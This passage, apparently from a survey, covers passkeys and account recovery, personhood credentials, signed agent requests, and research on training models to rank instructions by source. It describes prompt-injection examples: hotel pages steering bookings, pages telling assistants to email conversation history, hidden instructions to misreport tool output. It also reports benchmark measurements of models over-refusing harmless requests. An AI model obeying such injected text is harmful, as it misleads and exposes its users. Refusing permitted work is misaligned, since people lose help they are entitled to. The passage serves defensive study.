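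Official advice on passkeys has changed quickly. In January 2025, Whitehouse and colleagues wrote that the NCSC was not yet ready to recommend them for every service, mainly because of problems with lost devices, account recovery and inconsistent support. In *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026), the NCSC announced that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them, and two-step verification elsewhere. It judged passkeys at least as secure as traditional second factors against all the common attacks on credentials, and described every traditional method, including codes from an app, as inherently phishable.

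In the United States, NIST requires services that need its middle level of assurance to offer a phishing-resistant way to sign in, but those services can still let people use a password and a code.

### When the device is lost

A passkey stored on only one phone is lost if the phone is lost. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that such passkeys do not allow easy recovery from loss, and that none of the proposed recovery schemes is widely used. Synced passkeys reduce the problem because the credential manager copies them to the user's other devices through an online account. But someone who has lost her only device must then get back into that account, which she can do only if she has prepared for recovery.

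A service that never locks anyone out permanently needs another way in, and attackers can try it too. Suppose an attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of getting past the passkey and a one in 20 chance of persuading a helpline to reset the account. Making the passkey ten times as strong leaves the attacker's best chance at one in 20. In *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (2021), Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues found that 23 of the 100 most popular websites supported security keys, which work on the same principle as passkeys, and that all 23 also allowed weaker methods. Whitehouse and colleagues expect attackers to increasingly target account recovery as passkeys block their usual routes.

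The overlap problem is worse in recovery than in ordinary logins. A woman who has lost her phone, forgotten her password and borrowed a stranger's laptop looks much like a thief. In Google's data, people recovering accounts from familiar devices passed only 22 per cent of security questions and 7 per cent of requests for a printed backup code. They passed 55 per cent of phone prompts, but someone who has lost their phone can't use those.

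Attackers also make up a larger share of recovery requests than of logins. The earlier login example had a d′ of 2, one attacker in every thousand applicants, and a break-in a thousand times as harmful as a false rejection. The best threshold was 1. If attackers try recovery as often as they try the login page, but only one owner needs recovery for every hundred who log in normally, attackers make up about 9 per cent of recovery requests. The best threshold then rises to 3.3, which turns away 90 per cent of the owners.

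However, losing an account for good is much worse than retrying a password. If it is a hundred times worse, the best threshold returns to 1, and 16 per cent of attackers get in. Neither result is acceptable for an account that holds someone's savings or family photographs, so the service needs better evidence.

That evidence is easiest to gather before anything goes wrong. A user who registers a second device or a spare security key can later prove who she is without answering questions. The service can also delay recovery. If it waits three days and notifies every device and address on the account, an owner who still has access can cancel a thief's request, but an owner who has lost all access must wait three days to get back in.

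Google also doesn't let someone who fails a login challenge switch to a weaker class of challenge, according to Doerfler and colleagues. This rule stops attackers from working their way down to the easiest challenge, but it can lock out an account's owner until she gets back to a trusted device or network.

In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89 per cent of organisations said they could restore an employee's access after the loss of a passkey, most often through a secure administrative process. The question covered only false rejections, though. An administrator who reset every account on request would reliably restore employees' access, but would also let impostors in.

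Some people cannot use the main login method. Whitehouse and colleagues mention households that share one phone or tablet, people who go online mainly at a library, and people whose fingerprints or faces do not scan well. A service shuts these people out if it offers no alternative, and gives them less protection than everyone else if the alternative is weak.

### Proving that a user is a person

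A passkey shows that the same account holder has returned, but not that she is a real person or has only one account. A spammer can therefore register 10,000 accounts, each with a valid passkey. CAPTCHAs were supposed to prevent this, but programs can now solve many of them.

A personhood credential would replace the puzzle with a certificate. An issuer, such as a government office, would check once that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. Her device could then prove to any website that it holds a valid credential. If the issuer gives each person only one, and the website accepts each credential for only one account, the spammer would need credentials from 10,000 people to open 10,000 accounts, instead of 10,000 solved puzzles.

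The credential could become a universal identity card that lets websites and the issuer follow a person across the internet. Cryptography can prevent much of this. A device can prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and it can give each website a different pseudonym. A dating site would then recognise a returning member but could not link her to her account on a medical forum. The issuer would still know who had applied, and many people might reasonably not want a government or a company to have that information.

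Strong privacy also makes abuse harder to punish. If a website bans a pseudonym, the ban works only until the person gets a new one. People who lose their credentials need replacements. If a replacement produces a new pseudonym, a banned user can report a loss and start again. If it produces the old one, someone whose credential was stolen and misused may be permanently banned from every site the thief visited.

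People could also rent out their credentials, though this would be harder to do on a large scale than selling CAPTCHA solutions. At 31 seconds a puzzle, one worker can solve about 116 CAPTCHAs an hour for the same website, but could rent out a personhood credential for use there only once. A spammer would have to recruit a new person for each account, and the price would probably rise as he ran out of willing people. This limit would barely hinder a fraudster who needs only one convincing account. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an existing market for hiring people, RentAHuman.ai, where AI agents hire humans for physical tasks.

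A website could discourage renting by asking for a fingerprint or face scan each time, but this would not stop a cooperative owner and would burden everyone else. Owners might be more reluctant to rent if a ban took away something they valued, such as their own access to the site, but a ban would take nothing from an owner who had never heard of the site.

Requiring the credential would also exclude legitimate users. If 2 per cent of a website's legitimate users lack the documents or device needed to get one, the site turns them away before it has judged their behaviour. Refugees, people without a fixed address and those who share a phone would probably be over-represented among them. Letting them in by another route brings back the fallback problem, because spammers can use that route too.

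### Signed requests from AI agents

Websites increasingly receive visits from automated agents that openly identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that Xu and colleagues describe, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key so that the website can verify which agent or operator sent them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds shopping information that lets a merchant link a registered agent to a customer and control what the agent may pay for. An airline that recognises a customer's agent this way does not need to give it a CAPTCHA.

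The signature identifies whoever holds the key. Xu and colleagues point out that an operator can give the same credential to a person, a simple script and an autonomous agent, and all three would look the same to a website. They propose a reverse CAPTCHA to tell them apart. The visitor has to read instructions in ordinary language, remember details from one step to the next and finish faster than a person could. Their early evaluation used real agents but simulated the people. The test also wouldn't stop a person from handing it to an agent.

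Neither a signature nor a personhood credential shows what a visitor intends to do. A person with a valid credential can still commit fraud, and a verified customer can still misuse restricted AI capabilities that a developer makes available to them.

Identity is still useful because it gives the visitor something to lose, unlike a disposable account. If an operator needs months to build a reputation for its signing key, it can lose more from one ban than it would gain from a fraudulent sale. A website can also limit each operator's purchases or hold large orders for review, so it relies less on guessing intentions.

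This approach works only if the operator can control what its agent does. If a prompt injection on a hotel's page gets a customer's agent to book the most expensive suite, the booking request still carries a valid signature from a reputable operator, and the agent is still acting for a real customer who signed in with her own passkey. To refuse the instruction, the agent has to recognise that it came from the hotel's page and not from her.

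## How models are trained to rank instructions by source

An agent's system prompt, its user's request and the web pages it opens reach the model as one sequence of text, with markers showing where each begins. A sentence on a web page can influence the agent as strongly as the same sentence typed by the user, unless the model has been trained to treat text differently depending on its marker.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to private data and functions. Operating systems avoid the danger by giving programs different privileges. The researchers proposed training models to do the same with instructions, ranking the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs.

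### When instructions conflict

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-level instruction aligned if it has the same goals and rules as the instructions above it, and misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. Ideally, a model follows aligned instructions and ignores misaligned ones, refusing only when it has no other way to proceed.

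Suppose a cookery website's system prompt tells its agent to help with cooking and to give quantities in grams. A user asks for a lemon tart recipe in Spanish. The system prompt does not mention languages, so the agent should answer in Spanish. If she asked for ounces, the agent should follow the system prompt and use grams.

The agent then opens a web page that contains two instructions. One tells the reader to click a link for the full recipe, which the agent should do because it helps the user. The other tells AI assistants to send the user's conversation history to an email address. Neither the developer nor the user wanted that, so the agent should ignore it and carry on with the recipe. Both instructions come from the lowest-ranked source, so the agent has to tell them apart by whether they serve the user's task.

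Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a formula. They use OpenAI's later order, which places developer messages between system and user messages. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

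The model has to use both grams and Spanish, since one answer can do so. But an answer can't give quantities only in grams and also only in ounces, so the model disregards the request for ounces.

Taken literally, the formula would also allow the attacker's instruction. The agent could explain the tart in Spanish, use grams and send the conversation history without violating any higher-ranked instruction. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by counting irrelevant instructions as misaligned. A developer could also forbid the agent to send data anywhere, but nobody can list every unwanted action in advance.

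### Making the training examples

To teach a model to follow aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues had a language model write compound requests, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", and split them into pieces. They put the pieces at different levels, for example by asking for a poem in the system prompt and for Spanish in the user's message. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.

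For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. If that left nothing to answer, as when the user told the model to become something else entirely, they trained it to refuse.

A translation task has no aligned instructions, because the model should translate any commands in the text rather than follow them. Wallace and colleagues generated the correct answers by adding a warning to a model's prompt not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the cases where the model followed the planted instruction anyway, then trained the final model on the rest without the warning.

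Wallace and colleagues created attacks on web browsing by training a second model to insert instructions into search results and rewarding it when the insertions misled the original model. The correct answer was the one the original model would have given without the insertion. This training treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned, so it taught the original model to ignore even the link to the recipe. They listed this among the things they wanted to refine.

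Wallace and colleagues used the examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly by making the correct answers more probable and partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. The model's robustness improved by up to 63 per cent compared with a version that had not seen them, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system prompt. It improved by up to 34 per cent on types of attack that they had deliberately left out of the training, such as attempts to extract passwords. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without any training, helped much less.

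The trained model also made more false rejections. It followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model on most tests, but it more often refused innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests worded like attacks. Wallace and colleagues designed both tests to be unusually difficult and expected no noticeable loss in everyday use.

### Reasoning before answering

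In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) argued that a model should work out how its instructions relate before it answers. They collected 7,192 tasks in which the system prompt sets a rule that a simple program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections of the answer. In half of the tasks, another model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the rule, for instance by asking for a meal plan without any special formatting. The model being trained wrote its reasoning before its answer, and received a reward if the answer followed the system prompt's rule.

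On a separate test of conflicting instructions, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 34.8 per cent when it reasoned in its usual way, 46.5 per cent when the prompt told it to compare the instructions first, and 63.5 per cent after training. For a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, the prompt alone raised the score from 71.1 to 91 per cent, and training added only 1.5 points. Stronger models may already be able to resolve many of these conflicts and need only a reminder.

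The training tasks were unrelated to safety, but they still made the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, harder to misuse. With a list of safety rules in the system prompt, it complied with 64 per cent of disguised harmful requests before training and 41 per cent afterwards.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Zheng and colleagues wrote a fixed set of conflicts in advance, while Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, used an attacking model that keeps changing its approach. Each task begins with a simple high-level rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. The attacker writes a lower-level message meant to make the defending model break the rule, tries it on the current version of that model and revises it based on the result. After the attacker's last try, the defending model answers the final message several times, and a short program rewards the answers that kept the rule.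 As the defending model improves, the attacker has to find better attacks.

The tasks are deliberately easy. If a model failed because it could not count to a thousand, its failure would not show how it ranks instructions. A program grades the responses because models in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model grader.

A model could also earn rewards by learning a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden. In one, the system prompt gives a password and says it is not confidential, so a model that refuses to repeat it gets no reward.

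This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. It also raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents from 44 to 100 per cent.

People could still get past the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 workers to attack the original and trained models, and let them refine their attacks as they went. For each combination of model and task, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. Workers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of their assignments against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1 per cent when a second copy of the trained model checked the first copy's answers for violations.

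Training cut the success rate per attempt from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 46 for an even chance of success against the original model and about 170 against the trained one. Needing nearly four times as many attempts will deter some attackers, but not one who can automate them.

Guo and colleagues also trained a new attacker against a fixed copy of the improved model. The attacker started as a version of GPT-5 without safety training. It rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed steadily as it learned. Checking the answers with a second model slowed its progress considerably.

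### Treating some violations as worse than others

A web page that changes the tone of an answer does less harm than one that overrides the provider's safety policy. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, built this difference into training. Their hierarchy has five levels: the provider's policy, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Ten pairs of these levels can conflict.

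Their method starts from direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and trains it to favour one. Here the preferred answer follows the higher-level instruction and the other follows the lower. The standard method treats every pair alike. Bolliger and Jäger instead require the model to favour the right answer by a larger margin when the violation would be more serious. If the levels are numbered from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, and an instruction at level j tries to override one at level i, the extra margin is:

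δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

When a tool output contains an instruction to override the provider's policy, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. When the instruction is to override the user's message, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, a sixteenth as much.

The resulting model resolved 83.8 per cent of conflicts correctly, compared with 81.4 per cent for the standard method and 24.5 per cent for the original model. It scored highest, 97.5 per cent, when a tool output conflicted with the provider's policy, but averaged only 71.9 per cent on conflicts between neighbouring levels. Bolliger and Jäger trained a single 8-billion-parameter model once with each method, so the 2.4-point advantage over the standard method could be partly chance. They did not test against attackers who adapt, or on agents that take real actions.

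### What robustness costs in harmless requests

These three later methods have all been tested for over-refusal. The table compares versions of each method that differ in one component. The figures come from different tests and models, so only neighbouring rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and version | Attacks or conflicts handled correctly | Harmless requests handled correctly |
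|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, trained with reasoning | 58.8% | 97.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, trained without reasoning | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, with harmless look-alikes | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, without harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% |
| Bolliger and Jäger, margin by severity | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Bolliger and Jäger, standard method | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| Bolliger and Jäger, simpler margin with level signals | 71.9% | 97.6% |
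| Bolliger and Jäger, simpler margin without level signals | 67.7% | 42.4% |

Counting only attacks would favour the wrong version in two of these comparisons. Leaving out reasoning made Zheng and colleagues' model resist more harmful requests but also refuse more than a fifth of harmless ones. Leaving out the harmless look-alikes raised the robustness of Guo and colleagues' model by 1.6 points but lowered its performance on harmless requests by 12 points. It also cut the model's helpfulness score on a separate set of sensitive conversations from 77 to 61 per cent. A stricter criterion can produce part of such a change without any improvement in discriminability.

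The level signals in the last two rows are learned values added to each piece of text to indicate its level. Without them, the model refused more than half of all harmless requests. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that it could detect the markers around a passage but could not identify which level they stood for, so it refused any prompt with that structure.

Training can also affect quality in ways that refusal rates don't measure. Guo and colleagues' trained model kept its scores in science and mathematics, but graders preferred its answers to those of the older model o1 only 66 per cent of the time, down from 71.

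### Who sets the ranks

Somebody has to decide whose instructions prevail, so the ranking is a matter of policy as well as engineering. OpenAI publishes its policy in the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this document as its formal framework for how models should behave. The Model Spec has used five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root covers OpenAI's most basic rules, which nobody else can override, and guidelines are defaults that others can change.

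Zheng and colleagues tested their method on OpenAI's evaluation of whether models comply with the Model Spec. Qwen3-8B complied 74.3 per cent of the time at first. Adding OpenAI's usage policy and a reminder about the ranking to the prompt raised that to 86.6 per cent. Training raised it to 89.7 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, makes faithfulness the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. The change matters for careless users, whose instructions are often a poor record of what they want.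 It also makes training harder, because a program can check whether an answer contains "kiwi" much more easily than whether it serves someone's intent.

Bolliger and Jäger write that Anthropic's usage policy and constitutional principles also form several ranked tiers. They warn that any such ranking can benefit the organisation that sets it at the user's expense. For example, a company could use its higher rank to stop a model from acknowledging flaws in the company's product.

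### Ranks assigned while the agent is running

A few fixed levels may not be enough for an agent that works for a whole organisation. In a group chat, an administrator, a moderator and an ordinary member all count as "user". In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a number to each instruction when the agent runs. The prompt states that lower numbers take priority, so an instruction tagged 2 overrides one tagged 7. The software around the model assigns the numbers according to rules the developer sets.

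Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the coding half, a model must solve a programming problem while following a dozen style instructions, many of which conflict. For example, one might require tabs, another two-space indents and a third four-space indents. The other half adds conflicting instructions to tasks from 46 existing agents. None of the conflicts is presented as an attack.

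Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models tested, at 42.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2 per cent. A model fails the whole task if it misses one instruction. In the coding half, it has to satisfy six winning instructions on average. If it satisfied each one 92 per cent of the time, independently, it would satisfy all six 61 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks that a score of at least 80 per cent is achievable.

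Tasks get harder with more levels. When Zhang and colleagues went from six levels without conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts, keeping the number of winning instructions the same, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 solved 15.5 per cent of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9 per cent with it set to high.

Details that should not matter also affected the models' results. Zhang and colleagues changed the tags so that higher numbers took priority, and GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points. They then shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order, so every task kept the same correct answer. In five of the six models tested, at least 8 per cent of results switched between pass and fail, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

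### Which conflicts models still get wrong

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, a security company, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions at two levels. In some conflicts, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In the others, an instruction hidden in an email, file, web page or other tool output is meant to interfere with the user's task.

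On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time when it conflicted with the user's instructions, but kept to the user's task only 69.6 per cent of the time when tool outputs conflicted with it. The table shows how much the models varied.

| Model | System prompt upheld against user | User's task upheld against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
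| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A developer who tried Grok 4.20 only with difficult users would have a far too favourable impression of how it handles hostile web pages.

Of the system prompt rules, models most often broke the ban on all tool calls, which they followed 53.2 per cent of the time. They followed rules limiting how they could use a permitted tool 91.5 per cent of the time.

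Models often resisted instructions hidden in tool outputs when those instructions demanded dramatic actions. For example, they refused to close other customers' support tickets 94 per cent of the time. But they resisted an instruction to answer in a different language only 45.9 per cent of the time, and an instruction to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4 per cent. Misreporting can do much more harm than a change of language, because a user may sign a contract on the basis of the agent's false summary. The agent can mislead her in this way without taking any forbidden action.

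Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning about hidden instructions raised Grok 4.20's score on tool outputs from 31 to 88.9 per cent, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2 per cent.

The models rarely resisted hidden instructions by refusing to work. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 cases in which a model had resisted a hidden instruction and found that the model had completed all or most of the user's task in 96 per cent of them. On tasks without conflicting instructions, the models succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on average. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

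### Why source is a better signal than wording

Suppose an agent's input contains the sentence "Send the March accounts to this address". The agent should probably comply if the sentence came from the user's message, but not if it came from an invoice that the user wanted summarised. The wording cannot distinguish the two cases, because an attacker can copy a genuine request word for word. A reliable label identifying the source of the text can, because an attacker who controls only the invoice cannot choose its label.

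Models without enough training can give more weight to an instruction's claimed authority than to its actual source. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested three open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models obeyed the system prompt between 4 and 18 per cent of the time. When the user's message contained both conflicting instructions and attributed one to someone of higher standing, such as a chief executive rather than an intern, the models followed that instruction between 31 and 61 per cent of the time. Anyone can type such an attribution, so these models were giving weight to a signal that an attacker can forge.

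Zeng and colleagues corrected the ranking without training. Their method finds the parts of the network where the lower-ranked text influences the start of the answer more than the system prompt does, then amplifies the system prompt's contribution and weakens the other text's. The models then obeyed the system prompt 70 to 92 per cent of the time. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and must first identify the two conflicting passages.

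Ranking instructions by source works only if the sources are labelled correctly. Some attacks imitate the markers that separate messages, so that a tool output appears to come from someone with more authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes such mislabelling more dangerous, because a trained model gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. The paper therefore treats correct labelling as a separate security requirement. Training can also help a model recognise some forgeries. Guo and colleagues' model became better at resisting fake system messages, although it had not trained on that attack.

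Honest users and developers also mislabel text. A user who pastes a suspicious email into the chat and asks "what should I do about this?" gives the attacker's words the same rank as her own. A developer who puts a stranger's document in the same message as instructions gives the document the same rank as those instructions. Instructions can also arrive inside images. Earlier work had covered only text, so *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trains models on conflicts between text and images.

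Like a signature or a personhood credential, a correct label shows only where an instruction came from, not what its author intends. The landlord's email about the meter reading ranks as low as an attacker's, even though the tenant wants the agent to follow the landlord's. McCauley and colleagues distinguish between content supplied for a task and authority that someone higher up has delegated. For example, a system's instructions can require its agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, but a document does not gain authority by claiming to have it. The tenant can likewise delegate authority to the landlord's email, but if her instructions are vague, she may also delegate it to other text.

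### Can training solve prompt injection?

In January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". Companies can block attacks once somebody discovers them, but an endless supply remains. In their view, language models reduce different kinds of context to similarities between pieces of text. A restaurant worker who senses that something is wrong will ask the manager, whereas a model tends to decide without asking. They add that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from training.

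Later measurements suggest that training makes a substantial difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent on 1,824 tool-output conflicts, each run five times. GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3 differed by more than 90 points on the same conflicts, so vulnerability varies widely among models that all read commands and data through the same channel.

But those conflicts came from fixed templates, and the attacker did not study the model and try again. A perfect score on them does not show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Similarly, a fingerprint reader that rejects impostors who present their own fingers may still accept a mould of an authorised user's finger. When Guo and colleagues let people adapt their attacks, they still succeeded on 11.7 per cent of assignments, and the automated attacker kept improving for as long as it trained against a fixed model.

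Small failure rates also add up over repeated attempts. GPT 5.4 resisted 99.6 per cent of hidden instructions to take an unauthorised action. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not always independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist near copies of it. But an attacker who finds one version that works can send it to every user of the same model.

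Schneier and Raghavan also argue that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. The evidence partly supports them. GPT 5.4 resisted 81.2 per cent of the instructions hidden in tool outputs with reasoning turned off, 94.2 per cent with a low level of reasoning and 97.2 per cent with a medium level. The model became more secure by taking longer, but the low setting achieved most of the gain, so the loss of speed may be smaller than their claim implies.

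How much the two sides disagree depends on what "solve" means. Schneier and Raghavan write about preventing every attack, which no benchmark can establish because it can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. They admit that people fail this standard too, and describe a caller who pretended to be a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. If the standard is to do as well as a careful employee who is occasionally fooled, training may reach it, and the best models may already have done so for simple attacks. None of these studies ran the same attacks on people, so the comparison remains a guess.

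A model that fails as often as an employee poses a greater risk, though. A con artist has to deceive employees one at a time, and they warn each other. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on many others until the developer notices and retrains the model.

Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker and the defender together, so that each keeps learning from the other. They had trained only one at a time, with the other fixed. If joint training pushed the success rate of new attackers towards zero and kept it there, Schneier and Raghavan's claim about an endless supply of attacks would look much weaker. If each new attacker still succeeded, developers would have to limit what a deceived agent can do.

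## How models separate harmless requests from harmful ones

Ranking instructions by source doesn't separate a clumsy harmless request from a well-disguised harmful one when both come from the user. The model then has to classify each request by its content, often from a single sentence.

Some harmless requests sound dangerous. A programmer who asks "how to kill a python process" wants to stop a frozen program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to explain over-refusal. A model can learn to answer the question because it is harmless no matter who asks.

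With other requests, the danger depends on who is asking. "Find the security holes in this code" may come from the programmer who has to fix them or from a thief who plans to exploit them. A model given only those words has no basis for treating the two differently, however well it interprets them. Biology has many such cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask the same questions about the venom as they did.

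Context can sometimes show that a request is harmless, if the model uses it. Yang and colleagues used text-to-speech software to produce 500 spoken requests that sound harmful alone, then made them harmless by adding background sounds from AI-generated videos, such as a kitchen or a sports match. Judging by their scores, Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each refused about 83 per cent of the requests without the background. With it, they refused 17.8 and 66.2 per cent respectively, the lowest and highest rates among 12 models. Those figures give d′ values of about 1.9 and 0.5. But an attacker can play kitchen noises too, so this kind of context helps only against people who don't think of faking it.

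### What a stricter system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth studied whether system prompts help models tell unsafe requests from safe ones or just make them refuse more. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, distrusting quoted text, offering safe help, or treating harmful text as material to analyse.

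Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague refusal prompt might tell the model to be "safety-first". An explicit one described the requests to refuse, and the clearest also told the model what to do when unsure. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts across all families.

The researchers gave each model the same requests under different prompts. Ten of the 13 models responded to 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. They then calculated d′ and c from the shares of unsafe and safe requests that each model refused. The researchers counted a refusal as detecting an unsafe request, so a lower c here means more refusals, the reverse of the login examples.

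Models differed greatly in d′, from 0.98 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompts mainly changed c. After allowing for the other factors, prompt family accounted for 29 per cent of the remaining variation in c but only 8 per cent of that in d′. The average c was 0.553 when the prompt put answering first and 0.302 when it put refusing first, and c was lower in the second case for all 13 models. Making the prompts clearer lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363. It also raised d′ from 2.36 to 2.41, but that difference could be due to chance.

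The first two rows below show the refusal rates each criterion produces for a hypothetical model with a d′ of 2.3. The third row shows a better model with the more lenient prompt.

| Illustration | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt puts answering first | 2.3 | 0.553 | 72% | 4.4% |
| Prompt puts refusing first | 2.3 | 0.302 | 80% | 7.3% |
| Better model, prompt puts answering first | 3.0 | 0.553 | 83% | 2.0% |

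Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are unsafe. Changing the prompt to put refusing first stops about eight more unsafe requests and turns away about 2,900 more safe ones. Switching to the better model stops about ten more unsafe requests and turns away about 2,400 fewer safe ones.

The study provides little evidence about which of the strongest models is best. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests. The set that all 13 models answered contained eight unsafe requests, so a single refusal changes the refusal rate for unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. Even on that small set, prompts affected response bias (c) more than sensitivity (d′).

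A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 of the final labels and agreed with 72. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted clarifying questions as non-refusals, so asking a suspicious user what he was planning scored the same as letting the request through. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses in the wider study, so this choice could have greatly affected d′.

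### How often models refuse harmless requests

Models now rarely refuse the harmless requests in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six models on 7,664 requests from ten public test sets. Two other models judged each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both judged it to be one. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six models for five of the sets.

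| Test set | Type of request | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | Harmless | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% |

How well a model appears to separate harmful requests from harmless ones depends heavily on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, 1.6 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest and 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject. Its d′ is therefore about 4.3 with XSTest and 2.3 with FalseReject. Gupta and Tanwisuth's study took all its safe requests from XSTest, so its d′ values are probably higher than they would be with harder requests. But the harmless requests in both sets were chosen because they sound risky, so even the low refusal rates probably overstate how often models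 refuse ordinary users.

Counting refusals by looking for stock phrases is also unreliable. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers, so this method gives it a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent over all the requests, compared with 20.9 per cent according to the judges.

The rates in the table leave out requests blocked by a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or replies for signs of misuse. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 requests and the model itself refused 790. The classifier blocked 517 of the 5,914 requests in the harmless sets, or 8.7 per cent. On OR-Bench-Hard, it blocked 17.4 per cent and the model refused another 6.2 per cent. A developer who retrained only the model to refuse less would leave nearly three-quarters of those false rejections in place. The other five models had far fewer blocks, and two had almost none.

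A careless user who resends a refused harmless request, rather than rewording it as a capable adversary would, will usually be refused again. When Jordan put the refused harmless requests to the models four more times, between 1.9 and 15 per cent, depending on the model, received a mixture of answers and refusals. The figures are higher if disputed judgements count differently.

### When an irrelevant picture changes the answer

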